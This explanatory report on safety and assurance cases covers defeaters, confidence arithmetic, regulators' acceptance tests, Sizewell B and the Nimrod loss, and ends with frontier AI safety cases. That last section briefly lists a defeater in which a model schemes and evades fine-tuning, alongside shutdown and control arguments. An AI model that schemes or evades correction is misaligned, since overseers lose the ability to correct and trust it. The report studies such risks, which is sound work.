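Bloomfield and Rushby's wider approach, Assurance 2.0, puts the justification for the claims first and treats probability as a supplement. Reviewers check whether the argument is valid, meaning that the top claim would follow if all the evidence and reasoning were good. They then decide, yes or no, whether it is sound, meaning that the evidence and reasoning really are good. Developers of a less critical system can use evidence that costs less to produce, but their argument must still be sound.

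High confidence in a claim doesn't mean that the evidence justifies it, because the assessor may have been confident beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend testing the evidence separately, by comparing how probable it would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. If the ratio of these probabilities is close to 1, the evidence does little to help the assessor tell a true claim from a false one. I. J. Good and Alan Turing used the logarithm of this ratio in their wartime codebreaking.

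A model in the December 2025 report, which uses invented numbers, shows how an assessor can be highly confident in software even when the test evidence is weak. Correct software passes its tests 98.5% of the time, and incorrect software passes 33% of the time, mostly because the oracle is unreliable. After a pass, the assessor is 99.5% sure that the software is correct. But the other figures in the model imply that the assessor was already 98.5% sure before the tests, and a pass is only three times as likely for correct software as for incorrect software. Even if the software fails, it still has a 59% chance of being correct.

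Bloomfield and Rushby then add a check on whether the specification is clear enough to test. If testing begins only after this check gives a good result, incorrect software passes 13% of the time instead of 33%. Correct software is then about seven times as likely to pass as incorrect software. Confidence after a pass rises only from 99.49% to 99.85%, so an assessor who looked only at that figure might think the check achieved little.

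The ratio also helps when choosing further evidence. After thousands of successful tests, another success is likely whether or not the claim is true, so it adds little support. A different kind of evidence adds more if a good result would be unlikely were the claim false. This is the reason to add static analysis instead of running more tests.

Even accurate measurements can mislead if they support a different claim from the one that matters. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to support armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald noticed that the figures covered only the planes that had survived. Planes with many holes in their engines had not come back, so the engines needed the armour.

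### Defeaters and residual doubts

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might be wrong. Developers tend to notice evidence that supports what they already believe, so Bloomfield and Rushby want them to search deliberately for defeaters and want reviewers to add their own.

In the case for the shutdown system, a reviewer might first note only that something seems wrong with the oracle. The claim about the oracle and every claim that relies on it then count as unsupported. The reviewer then makes the objection more precise by suggesting that the testers built the oracle from an old version of the requirements. If the version records show that they used the current one, the developer has refuted the defeater and the claim counts as supported again, though someone could challenge the records in turn. If the testers did use the old version,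 the developer has to correct the testing or change the argument.

A defeater that turns out to be right removes the developer's reason for believing the claim, but it doesn't prove the claim false. For example, the shutdown system's pfd may still be below 1 in 1,000 even if the oracle is out of date. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest keeping a record of resolved defeaters, since later reviewers may well have the same doubts.

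Some defeaters remain because resolving them would be impossible or too expensive. For example, engineers may design a system to survive one sensor failure and have good records showing that this is enough, but two sensors could still fail on the same day. A residual doubt is a defeater that the developer has knowingly accepted without refuting or removing it. Bloomfield and Rushby require the developer to show that the chance that accepting it is a mistake, combined with the worst possible consequences, is below a set threshold.

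They also want someone to consider the total. Ten unresolved warnings from a static analysis tool might be acceptable when 100 would not be, while warnings about programming style may be harmless in any number. They usually express this judgement in words, but it is an estimate of expected loss. Suppose each warning has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of leading to an accident that does £1 billion of harm. One warning then adds £10,000 a year to the expected loss, and 100 add £1 million, which was the designers' entire allowance for the shutdown system.

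### Whether an assessor can know that a case is indefeasible

Bloomfield and Rushby require a finished case to be indefeasible, which means that no credible new information would change the decision it supports. Some doubts can remain if the developer has identified them and shown that they don't affect the decision. Developers and reviewers can stop work when the case reaches this standard.

It is hard to see how anyone could know that it has, because the standard concerns information that nobody has found yet. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that fallible people can't know that the premises of a case are true, and can only try to establish "indefeasible belief that they are so". In the 2022 report they mention assumptions that people make without noticing as a particularly difficult source of error. A reviewer can't easily challenge an assumption that nobody has written down.

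For example, an assessor who had searched carefully for flaws before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened might have judged its safety case indefeasible, despite the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom later found. Their correction lowered the estimated risk and so did not change the decision, which means the flaw did not make the case defeasible under the definition. But the assessor would have been right partly by luck, because nobody could have known in advance whether the correction would raise or lower the estimate.

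An assessor can therefore be confident, but not certain, that a case is indefeasible. That confidence is a probability, even if nobody writes it down, and people can disagree about which possibilities are "credible". The standard is still useful as an instruction to ask what discovery would reverse the decision, and then look for it. A search by independent people that finds nothing new is better evidence than the developer's own failure to think of an objection.

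This affects the 90% prior confidence that predictions from operating records often need. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged in 2022 that it might be hard to reach that figure with their calculations. They expected the final decision to be a human judgement of the whole case, including its logic, the search for defeaters and the remaining doubts. The prior confidence used in those predictions would then be an expert's summary of a review, not the result of a calculation.

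### Eliminative argumentation and confidence arguments

In eliminative argumentation, the argument consists of a search for defeaters. The developer lists the ways in which a system could be unsafe and tries to eliminate each one, instead of collecting support for the claim that it is safe. Charles Weinstock, John Goodenough and Ari Klein developed the method from an idea that Francis Bacon published in 1620, that a theory gains support as people rule out the reasons why it might be false.

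Goodenough and his colleagues proposed measuring progress with a count, such as 8 resolved defeaters out of 10. They did not intend this as an 80% probability, and they did not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. The count is easy to understand, but it gives a trivial defeater the same weight as a fatal one. A developer who thinks of 90 easy defeaters and resolves them all can raise the count from 8 out of 10 to 98 out of 100, even if the two still unresolved are serious. Some practitioners told Diemert and colleagues that developers can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater, which could inflate the apparent confidence in the same way.

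Experts also disagree about whether resolving a defeater should only restore the confidence an argument had before the objection, or raise it above that level because the argument has survived a challenge. The law of total expectation supports some increase, but only if the challenge could have succeeded. For example, an assessor who thought there was a 5% chance that the oracle was out of date should be more confident after learning that it wasn't.

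In 2011, Richard Hawkins and colleagues instead kept the safety argument and the reasons for trusting it in separate documents, or at least separate structures. For the shutdown system, the main argument would go from the test results to the claimed pfd. A marker at the link between them would direct the reader to a confidence argument explaining why the oracle, the choice of demands and the test records can be trusted. This keeps the main argument short enough for a plant manager to follow, while a specialist can examine the details in the confidence argument.

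If the confidence argument is kept separate, a busy reader can accept the main argument without reading the confidence argument. Eliminative argumentation makes doubt much harder to ignore, but the result can be long, and pages of objections may alarm readers unfamiliar with the method. The side claims in Assurance 2.0 are a compromise, since they keep the conditions for each step beside that step. The methods can also be combined. For example, a confidence argument could consist of defeaters and the answers to them. With any of these methods, someone still has to judge whether the list of doubts is complete.

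### What practitioners do

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, with an average of 16 years' experience in the field. They came from industries including cars, aviation, defence, railways and nuclear power. All 19 had relied on reviews by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only five described a systematic review of each step of reasoning, and three had used separate confidence arguments.

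Several interviewees found defeaters valuable. One had written safety cases for several releases of a product before trying defeaters, and the first attempt revealed about 25 problems that the earlier cases had missed. Roughly half were not easy to fix. But interviewees also complained that they had no clear rule for when to stop looking for defeaters. Indefeasibility is supposed to provide one, but someone still has to decide when the search has been thorough enough to justify claiming indefeasibility.

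Only two interviewees had used a numerical method on a real system. Thirteen viewed such methods negatively. They doubted that the results were trustworthy, that experts could supply the inputs, or that a regulator would accept the answer. One engineer imagined claiming 86% confidence that a system would not harm anyone, and then having to defend the mathematics to a regulator. Others did not know how to interpret a result such as 0.82, or whether an increase to 0.87 would be enough to justify deploying the system.

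The amount of work was another obstacle, because few reviewers could think carefully about every number these methods need. An industrial case can have about 500 nodes. One method based on Bayesian networks needs two numbers for each node, or about 1,000 in all. A method based on Dempster–Shafer theory needs three or four for each node, or at least 1,500 in all.

The interviews are better evidence of what engineers do than of what works. Diemert and colleagues recruited people through their professional networks, and Diemert had previously published on eliminative argumentation, so users of defeaters may be overrepresented. Most of the critics of numerical methods had never used one on a real project. Of the two who had, one was positive and the other's opinion was unclear. The popularity of review doesn't show that it is reliable either, and one interviewee thought people trust it too much.

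### Numbers and false precision

One objection from interviewees was that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Managers are used to trusting engineers' figures, and may not realise that a confidence of 86% came from a series of guesses. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers were seriously worried about how its rubber seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

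Words can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed partly because officials had different ideas of what a "fair chance" of success meant. An assessor who is "very confident" in a shutdown system could mean 99% or 99.9%. At a reactor like plant B, where a false claim means certain failure, the remaining doubt adds about £10 million a year to the expected loss at 99%, but only £1 million at 99.9%. A regulator who avoids numbers still chooses between these possibilities without noticing.

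The objection applies most strongly to a single figure for the top claim, presented without the judgements behind it, and much less to rough figures for individual claims. Reviewers can use rough figures to find the weak parts of an argument, compare two versions of it or decide where more evidence would be most useful. Bloomfield and Rushby mainly recommend numbers for these purposes. A method can serve them even if its final result is unreliable, provided that reviewers look at the figures for each claim and understand why they differ.

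If a decision depends on the final figure, the assessor should check how much that figure changes when the inputs change. For the case with twenty claims, suppose the assessor can't say whether confidence in each is 98% or 99.5%. The product rule gives 67% at the low end and 90% at the high end. If the regulator requires 95%, the case fails anywhere in that range, so the imprecision doesn't matter. If the regulator requires 80%, the assessor should report the whole range and look for evidence that would narrow it, because reporting only 82%, the result for 99% confidence in each claim, would suggest that the case had passed.

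## What regulators and standards require before acceptance

The assessor of that twenty-claim case needs to know what level of confidence the regulator requires, such as 80% or 95%, but regulators rarely specify one. They ask whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) or below a numerical limit, whether the developer has done a prescribed amount of work, or whether the argument is persuasive. Some standards state a level of confidence, but only for parts of a case, such as hardware failure rates.

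### The wording of the tests

British defence is the most open about making acceptance depend on persuasion. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure for the teams that buy and support military equipment, defines a safety case as an argument that provides a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe. These qualities can conflict. An argument with 500 claims may be valid but too long for the person who signs it to understand, and a short, compelling one may leave out the difficult parts.

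The UK Ministry of Defence also applies ALARP, with three regions of risk like HSE's, in its *Risk and ALARP Evaluation* procedure (2021). The procedure warns teams not to respond to a failed test by changing the criteria.

A nuclear licensee must show that its operations and equipment are safe and that risks are ALARP (Parkes, 2022, *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK*). For software, ONR's principle is that developers must also demonstrate "production excellence" and "confidence-building" measures, "commensurate with the level of reliability required" (quoted by Guerra and Sheridan in a paper from the safety consultancy Adelard). Production excellence means good work at every stage from the first specification onwards. The confidence-building measures are independent checks of the finished software.

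Australia's offshore regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), has less freedom to refuse a safety case. Under the Australian Government's *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024* (2024), it "must accept" one that meets the listed conditions. The case must be "appropriate to the facility and to the activities conducted at the facility" and contain a long list of required material, including an assessment of every hazard that could cause a major accident and the measures needed to make each risk ALARP.

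The law allows the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) to grant a licence for a rocket launch from Britain if it thinks fit. The CAA's *Spaceflight Regulatory Objectives* (2026) explains that the applicant must have taken "all reasonable steps" to make the risks to other people as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The remaining risk must also be acceptable, so an applicant who has taken all those steps can still be refused a licence.

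For aircraft software, DO-178C sets objectives for the developer's work, such as checking the requirements and testing the code. The number of objectives depends on how much harm a failure could do. The developer does not have to write an explicit safety case.

| Regime | Who accepts | Independent review |
|---|---|---|
| UK defence | The project official with delegated responsibility for safety | A safety auditor, if the project appoints one |
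| UK nuclear | ONR, where an operation needs its permission | Separate checks of the software, and ONR's own inspectors |
| Australian offshore | NOPSEMA | A validator, if NOPSEMA requires one |
| UK spaceflight | The CAA | CAA staff, with inspections or outside analysis if necessary |
| Aircraft software | The aviation authority | For some objectives, someone other than the developer of the item checks it |

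### Independence and authority

In defence, the official who accepts the case works for the organisation that wants the equipment. By signing the safety case report, which summarises the evidence at a particular stage, the official accepts responsibility for the risk. The official can overrule the independent auditor, but must justify doing so with argument and evidence. If the official keeps discounting the same safety advice, someone more senior must endorse the decision. If a safety case concludes that a system is not safe enough, the duty holder, usually in the front-line command, decides whether to use it anyway.

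These rules make it harder to quietly ignore an auditor, but they do not give the auditor a veto. In the ministry's procedure, the phrase "if appointed" repeatedly follows mentions of an auditor, which suggests that a project may not have one. Military equipment may also need approval from outside the project, and the Defence Safety Authority can withdraw permission to operate it.

For offshore facilities, the operator provides the validation, but NOPSEMA must be satisfied that the validators had the competence and data to reach an independent opinion. The operator and NOPSEMA normally agree on the scope of the validation before the operator submits the safety case. The validation must support its conclusions "to the level of assurance reasonably required by NOPSEMA", which comes close to a confidence threshold, but the regulations give no number. The validation covers only the design, construction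 and installation of the facility, or a significant change to it, so nobody has to validate the operator's estimates of how often accidents will happen.

The 2024 regulations also involve NOPSEMA earlier. They were due to take effect on 12 June 2025, according to NOPSEMA's *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024*. The company behind a new production facility must now describe the design to the regulator before construction starts, with a summary of the other options it considered. This makes it harder for an operator to pass the ALARP test by considering few alternatives.

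An Australian operator must submit a revised safety case at least every five years, and sooner if the technical knowledge behind it becomes outdated or the risk rises significantly. If NOPSEMA rejects the revision, the previous case stays in force until NOPSEMA withdraws its acceptance, which requires at least 30 days' notice. A rejected revision therefore does not automatically close an existing facility, although a new facility cannot open until NOPSEMA accepts its case. NOPSEMA's inspectors have separate powers to deal with urgent dangers.

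### What happens when the evidence is weak

The CAA can refuse a launch licence because the applicant "has not provided sufficient evidence to form a conclusion", even if it has not found the launch dangerous. Doubt therefore counts against the applicant, but the CAA uses its own judgement to decide how confident it needs to be. Its staff first check that the safety case contains enough information to assess, then review it broadly and look closely at the critical areas.

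NOPSEMA's *ALARP Guidance Note* (2022), written under the previous regulations, tells operators to replace uncertain estimates with "conservative (worst case) assumptions", for example when they use new technology or when experts disagree. Using worst-case assumptions at the chemical plant would have raised the ceiling on the valve's price from £540,000 to £54 million. The guidance doesn't specify how unlikely a worst case has to be before an operator can ignore it. NOPSEMA also refuses "reverse ALARP", in which an operator removes a protection because the savings exceed the value of the added risk.

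Defence projects can go ahead with incomplete information by attaching "caveats", or limits on the equipment's use, to the safety case. For example, a vehicle might be restricted to low speeds until its brake trials are finished. Like a trial at low power, such a restriction can reduce the confidence required. Under the ministry's procedure, the responsible official should consider how users will learn of the limits, how the limits will be enforced, and whether they could interact to make the system less safe.

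Under the same procedure, the project decides, with expert advice, when confidence is high enough to stop further analysis. After that, people should still challenge the evidence and arguments "in an attempt to refute them" throughout the system's life. This is close to a search for defeaters, though the procedure doesn't specify who should do it or how often.

Nuclear regulators respond to uncertainty about software by asking for more than one kind of evidence. An older ONR guide, since superseded, described the technology as "not amenable to traditional methods of reliability assessment". A common position published by ONR adds that assessors cannot rely only on checking and testing the final code, because the quality of the specification and design also matters. Each kind of evidence forms a "leg" of the safety case, and a weakness in one leg need not undermine the others.

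A second leg of the argument adds less confidence if it relies on the same assumptions as the first. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that each of two legs would establish the claim. If the legs fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. But if there is also a 2% chance that the requirements both legs rely on are wrong, the total doubt is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025, or about 2.2%. Most of that doubt comes from the shared requirements, so checking the code against them again will hardly reduce it.

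### A limit on expected casualties

Spaceflight regulators come closest to using expected loss as an acceptance test. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* (2021) lists the limits that other launching nations used at the time. The United States and Australia allowed up to 0.0001 expected casualties per launch, or one casualty in 10,000 launches on average. France allowed up to 0.00002 per launch, and all three countries allowed up to 0.0001 per re-entry.

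The British regulator compares an applicant's estimates with an indicative framework based on these limits and on HSE's regions of risk. It then considers other matters, including public concern and the effect on neighbouring countries. It does not expect a detailed cost-benefit analysis. An earlier draft, the UK Government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, states that such an analysis on its own "is not acceptable as an ALARP case".

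A limit on expected casualties is only as good as the estimate that the regulator compares with it. Suppose a launch company calculates 0.00005 expected casualties, half the American limit, but the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the company's model of falling debris is badly wrong. If it is wrong, the expected number is 0.01. The overall figure is then

0.99 × 0.00005 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00015

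which is one and a half times the limit. A regulator that looked only at the company's calculation would accept the launch. To apply the limit properly, the company would have to include doubt about its own model in the estimate.

A limit for each mission also does not restrict the number of missions. A company that made 100 launches at the American limit would cause 0.01 expected casualties. Australia limited the risk to any one person to 1 in a million per mission and 1 in 100,000 per year, so someone living near the launch site could be exposed to only ten launches a year at the full per-mission limit.

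ONR also has numerical targets, in the safety assessment principles it last revised in 2020. Meeting them does not replace the ALARP test.

### Graded assurance for aircraft software

Under DO-178C, engineers first classify the worst effect that a software failure could have on the aircraft. The classification determines the software's level, and the level determines how much work the developer must do:

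| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Levels A and B differ mainly in the independence and depth of the checks. Suppose a program must raise an alarm if the temperature or the pressure is too high. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the code, which one test that triggers the alarm can do. At level B, the tests must also make the decision come out both true and false, which takes two tests. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: one with both readings normal, one with only the temperature high, and one with only the pressure high.

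The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency both recognise DO-178C as a way to comply with their rules. They review the developer's plans at the start and its results at the end, though the FAA delegates many of these checks to approved engineers, some of whom work for the manufacturer.

Grading the work lets developers know in advance what they must produce and makes two authorities likely to reach the same decision. But DO-178C doesn't translate any level into a failure rate or a probability that the software is free of faults, so nobody can calculate from the level whether the software meets the aviation target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Holloway, at NASA, has worked to reconstruct DO-178C's unstated argument, which suggests that the reasons for its objectives aren't obvious even to specialists.

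The result also depends on the first step, classifying how severe a failure would be. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after receiving a faulty sensor reading. Boeing had classified an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. The software met its requirements, so more work to show that it did would not have removed the danger.

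The Ministry of Defence tells its projects that arguments based on evidence about the product are generally more credible than those based on the development process. DO-178C requires both kinds of evidence, since its objectives include extensive testing. A developer who can show only that engineers followed every procedure has weaker evidence, because the engineers may have followed the procedures carelessly.

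### The confidence figures in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 sets numerical requirements and prescribes work that developers must do. Its second edition (2010) gives explicit confidence levels for hardware failure rates, which engineers can measure. Failure-rate data should have a statistical confidence level of at least 70%. One route to compliance relies on field experience with the components, and developers who take it must improve the system until they are more than 90% confident that it meets its target for random hardware failures.

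The choice of confidence level matters most when data are scarce. If a type of relay has run for a million hours without failing, engineers can be 70% confident that it fails less than 1.2 times per million hours. At 90% confidence the limit rises to 2.3, and at 99% to 4.6, almost four times the 70% limit. These confidence levels are statistical, so they do not account for the possibility that some failures went unrecorded.

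An annex to the standard gives what it calls initial guidelines on a statistical method for existing software with a long operating history, with figures for 95% and 99% confidence. Showing that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence and about 4,600 at 99%. Most software can't meet the method's conditions, which include an unchanged version and the same mix of demands as in the past. A nearly identical pattern of use isn't enough, because a small change in inputs may make the program follow a path it has never taken before.

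In 2007 Bloomfield and colleagues criticised the standard for setting confidence levels for these parts but not for the SIL as a whole. The 2010 edition only partly addressed this criticism. It introduced "systematic capability", a grade from 1 to 4 defined as a measure of confidence that a component's protection against design faults meets the requirements of the corresponding SIL, but it attaches no probability to any grade. Developers usually earn a grade by using the techniques in the standard's tables, which recommend more demanding methods at higher levels. The grade can also depend on the component's record in use.

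A SIL 3 certificate may therefore combine hardware in which the developer has 90% confidence with software whose grade has no confidence figure. If an assessor were only 80% sure that the software met SIL 3, confidence in the whole function could not exceed 80%, however good the hardware was. The 2007 criticism still applies to the 2010 edition in this respect. The standard requires a more independent assessor at higher levels, and one from a separate organisation at SIL 4, but it doesn't set how confident the assessor must be.

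### Sizewell B

Sizewell B was the first British reactor to use software in its primary protection system. The system contained roughly 100,000 lines of code, and the operator, Nuclear Electric, originally wanted to claim a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000. There was no accepted way to demonstrate that figure for a program that large.

The regulator asked for a case with two legs, much like those in today's principle. The first was the quality of the supplier's development process, and the second was an independent examination of the finished product, in which engineers analysed the code mathematically, compared the source code with the program that would run, and tested the system. The work was expensive, and much of it was harder because it came after the software had been written.

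The assessors had doubts about the development process, so they credited the system with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no better than 1 in 1,000. The reactor could still meet its safety targets because a secondary protection system, which used simple hardware logic instead of software, covered the more frequent kinds of fault. The regulator licensed the plant, and it began to supply electricity in 1995.

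Whether a factor of ten was enough depends on what the assessors thought might be wrong. Suppose an assessor gives an 80% chance that the pfd is 1 in 10,000, a 19.9% chance that it is 1 in 1,000 and a 0.1% chance that it is 1 in 10. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about 0.0004, which is below 1 in 1,000. If the chance of the worst value rises to 1% and that of the middle value falls to 19%, the result is about 0.0013, which is too high even for the weaker claim. Weakening the claim tenfold is therefore a good response when assessors suspect that the software is somewhat worse than its developers believe. If they suspect it might be useless, they need a check that could reveal the fault or a backup that would still work.

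At Sizewell B the backup may have mattered more than the reduced figure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fault occurs once a year and the secondary system fails on 1 demand in 1,000, independently of the primary one. If the primary system's pfd is 1 in 1,000, the chance that both fail is one in a million a year. If its pfd is actually 1 in 10, the chance rises to 1 in 10,000 a year. With that pfd and no secondary system, the plant would average one failed shutdown every ten years.

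A drawback of the reduction is that a claim of 1 in 1,000 looks as precise as the original, so a reader who sees only the final figure may not realise that it already includes an allowance for doubt.

### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded as the crew tried to reach Kandahar, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

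Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably escaped during the refuelling and reached a duct carrying very hot air in a compartment beside a fuel tank. The danger had been in the design for decades. The duct was part of the original aircraft, and engineers added to the hot-air system around 1979. In 1989 they fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment, which created a new way for fuel to escape.

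The aircraft had a safety case that was meant to find this kind of hazard. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had drawn it up with the Ministry of Defence's project team between 2001 and 2005, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers. When BAE Systems presented its work as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. According to the review, BAE Systems did not make this clear to its customer, the project team did not examine the work properly, and QinetiQ supported the result without adequate checks.

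Haddon-Cave thought the deeper problem was that people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. The safety case then became paperwork to confirm what everyone already believed. The operating record was much weaker evidence than they thought. With no other information, 30 years without a particular accident gives only about an even chance of avoiding it for another 30, even if nothing changes. The Nimrod had changed, since some refuelling equipment was added after the record began and the aircraft was ageing.

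The completed case should not have made anyone more confident, because these reviewers would apparently have signed it whether or not the aircraft was safe. The independent adviser's approval had the same defect. A later reader could have tested the process by asking for a hazard the review had discovered, a design change it had caused, or an occasion when the adviser had refused to sign. An even simpler check was to count the open hazards, which would have shown that most of the work was unfinished.

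A numerical threshold might not have saved XV230, because people who believed that the aircraft was safe anyway could have reported 99% confidence as easily as they signed the documents. Haddon-Cave instead recommended shorter, more readable documents, written with the people who operate the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that the writers would start by looking for danger. The ministry has kept the old name, but in its current procedure it tells contractors not to write a safety case in isolation and asks for input from users.

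The safety cases for Sizewell B and the Nimrod both had independent review. At Sizewell B, assessors reduced the claim when they found weaknesses, and another protection system was in place in case they had missed any. On the Nimrod, unresolved hazards led to no changes, and no other protection could put out a fire in that compartment. An assessor can learn more about whether a review was genuine from how bad findings were handled than from the number of signatures.

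### Whether safety cases make systems safer

There is little direct evidence that safety cases improve safety. Britain extended them to offshore platforms after an explosion and fires on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended them along with more than 100 other measures, and companies changed their equipment, training and management in the same years, so nobody can attribute later improvements in offshore safety to safety cases alone.

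The Ministry of Defence's procedure calls the safety case best practice. Its reasons include that almost all highly complex industries now use safety cases and that written records survive staff turnover. It also says that safety cases reduce accidents when combined with good management and a strong safety culture, but gives no figures for the reduction. Wide adoption shows that regulators find safety cases useful, but regulators also copy one another, and a legal requirement would make safety cases common even if they achieved nothing.

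A direct comparison is difficult because major accidents are rare. Suppose each plant without a safety case has a major accident once in 10,000 years on average, and safety cases halve the rate. If researchers followed 1,000 plants of each kind for 20 years, they would expect two accidents at the plants without safety cases and one at the plants with them. Chance could easily produce that difference, or reverse it. Plants that need safety cases are also usually more dangerous than plants that don't, so a simple comparison would make safety cases look harmful.

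Commercial aviation is an awkward comparison for supporters of safety cases, because airliner software has an excellent record under prescribed objectives that don't require an explicit safety argument. But airlines also report incidents quickly, manufacturers change their designs slowly, and millions of flights reveal problems that testing missed. An industry without these advantages might not get the same results from the same objectives.

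Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that the evidence that safety cases work was too thin to justify relying on them. She also thought that asking engineers to argue that a system is safe encourages them to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The Nimrod safety case is a clear example, but it doesn't prove that safety cases usually fail in this way, because those that prevent accidents don't lead to public inquiries.

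Better evidence could come from the faults that safety cases reveal. One of Diemert and colleagues' interviewees found about 25 problems by looking for defeaters, but this supports that technique more than safety cases in general. Researchers could learn more by planting known faults in realistic designs and giving the designs to different teams, some writing safety cases and others following a checklist or a prescriptive standard. The share of planted faults each team found would show whether writing and reviewing the argument helps people notice danger, though not how many lives it saves. Researchers could finish the experiment in months instead of waiting decades for accidents.

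## How developers and evaluators judge safety cases for frontier AI

Since 2024, developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have taken an interest in safety cases. They have no equivalent of IEC 61508 or DO-178C that specifies how much evidence is enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early paper by Buhl and colleagues, takes "safe enough" to mean that a system "does not pose unacceptable risk". A developer who adopts this definition still has to decide which risks are unacceptable and how sure to be that a model does not pose them.

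### A case that a model cannot help attackers

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to measure confidence in one such case. They started from a template by Goemans and colleagues, whose top claim is that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template uses an inability argument, which claims that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm, so the case doesn't rely on safeguards. A control argument instead claims that the model could do harm but safeguards would prevent it.

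One half of the template is about known methods of attack. A developer can test whether a model would help criminals use them, for example by comparing its scores with those of an apprentice in cybersecurity. The other half is the claim that the model poses no risk of new types of attack, which nobody can test for in advance. Barrett and colleagues filled in this half with hypothetical details:

1. The developer detects any new type of attack within 1 day.
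2. The developer revises the safety case within 5 days of detection.
3. If the top claim no longer holds, the developer takes the model offline within 1 day.
4. These steps follow one another without delay, so the model is offline within 7 days.
5. No new type of attack has ever cost more than $1 billion in the 7 days after its detection, so an attack that uses AI won't either.

The claim of "no risk" therefore depends on losses staying below $1 billion. Barrett and colleagues don't present this as a strong argument, and they point out that it counts only financial harm. The last step also assumes that attacks using AI would spread no faster than earlier attacks. Taking the model offline would not stop an attacker who had already stolen a copy.

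### Language models as a panel of experts

Evaluators can check some claims in a safety case against a test report, such as whether a model scored above an apprentice, but they can only forecast whether executives would switch off a profitable model within a day. Barrett and colleagues wanted a forecasting method that outsiders could repeat, so they chose the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

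The experts were 50 instances of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each instance gave a probability in each round. The rounds ended when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final average gave more weight to instances whose answers had changed least between rounds.

Barrett and colleagues first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions all postdated the model's training data, and their answers were known by the time of the study. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters and was better calibrated on this set, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. Its members also tended to disagree more on questions the panel got wrong.

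The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was to hold:

| Defeater | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined test scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a model down | 67% |
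| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% |
| Developers cannot see how others enhance the model | 62% |
| The model schemes and evades fine-tuning | 19% |

Barrett and colleagues expected developers to deal with most of these before relying on the case. If a developer left them all unresolved, the chance that none holds would be at most 27%, because the most likely one has a 73% chance of holding. If they were independent, that chance would be about 1 in 3,700.

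When Barrett and colleagues repeated the process 10 times, the estimates for each defeater varied by only a few points. They count this as an advantage over human experts, whose judgements differ widely. But 50 copies of one model share the same training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that an estimate is right than agreement among 50 people would be.

The good result on Metaculus offers limited reassurance, because every question there had a definite answer by a definite date. The claim "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" has no date and doesn't specify how many attacks or how serious, so nobody will be able to check whether 69% was a good estimate.

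### Where the 99.3% comes from

The best-known result from Barrett and colleagues concerns the claim that the developer can take the model offline within 7 days, and it doesn't use the panel's figures. The claim has seven parts. Three are the steps of detection, revision and shutdown, each with its own evidence. Another three are side claims, one for each step, such as the claim that a test of the emergency shutdown was realistic. The seventh is a side claim that there are no delays between steps.

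With illustrative figures that included 60% for detection, 90% for revision and 80% for shutdown, the product rule gave about 20% confidence in the whole claim. The sum of doubts exceeded 100%, so that rule gave zero. Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95%, with the same confidence *p* in every part:

- product rule: *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* is about 99.27%
- sum of doubts: 7 × (1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* is about 99.29%

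The 99.3% is therefore a result of arithmetic and would be the same for seven parts of a pump. It depends on two rules that Bloomfield and Rushby proposed for Assurance 2.0 but no longer recommend for general use.

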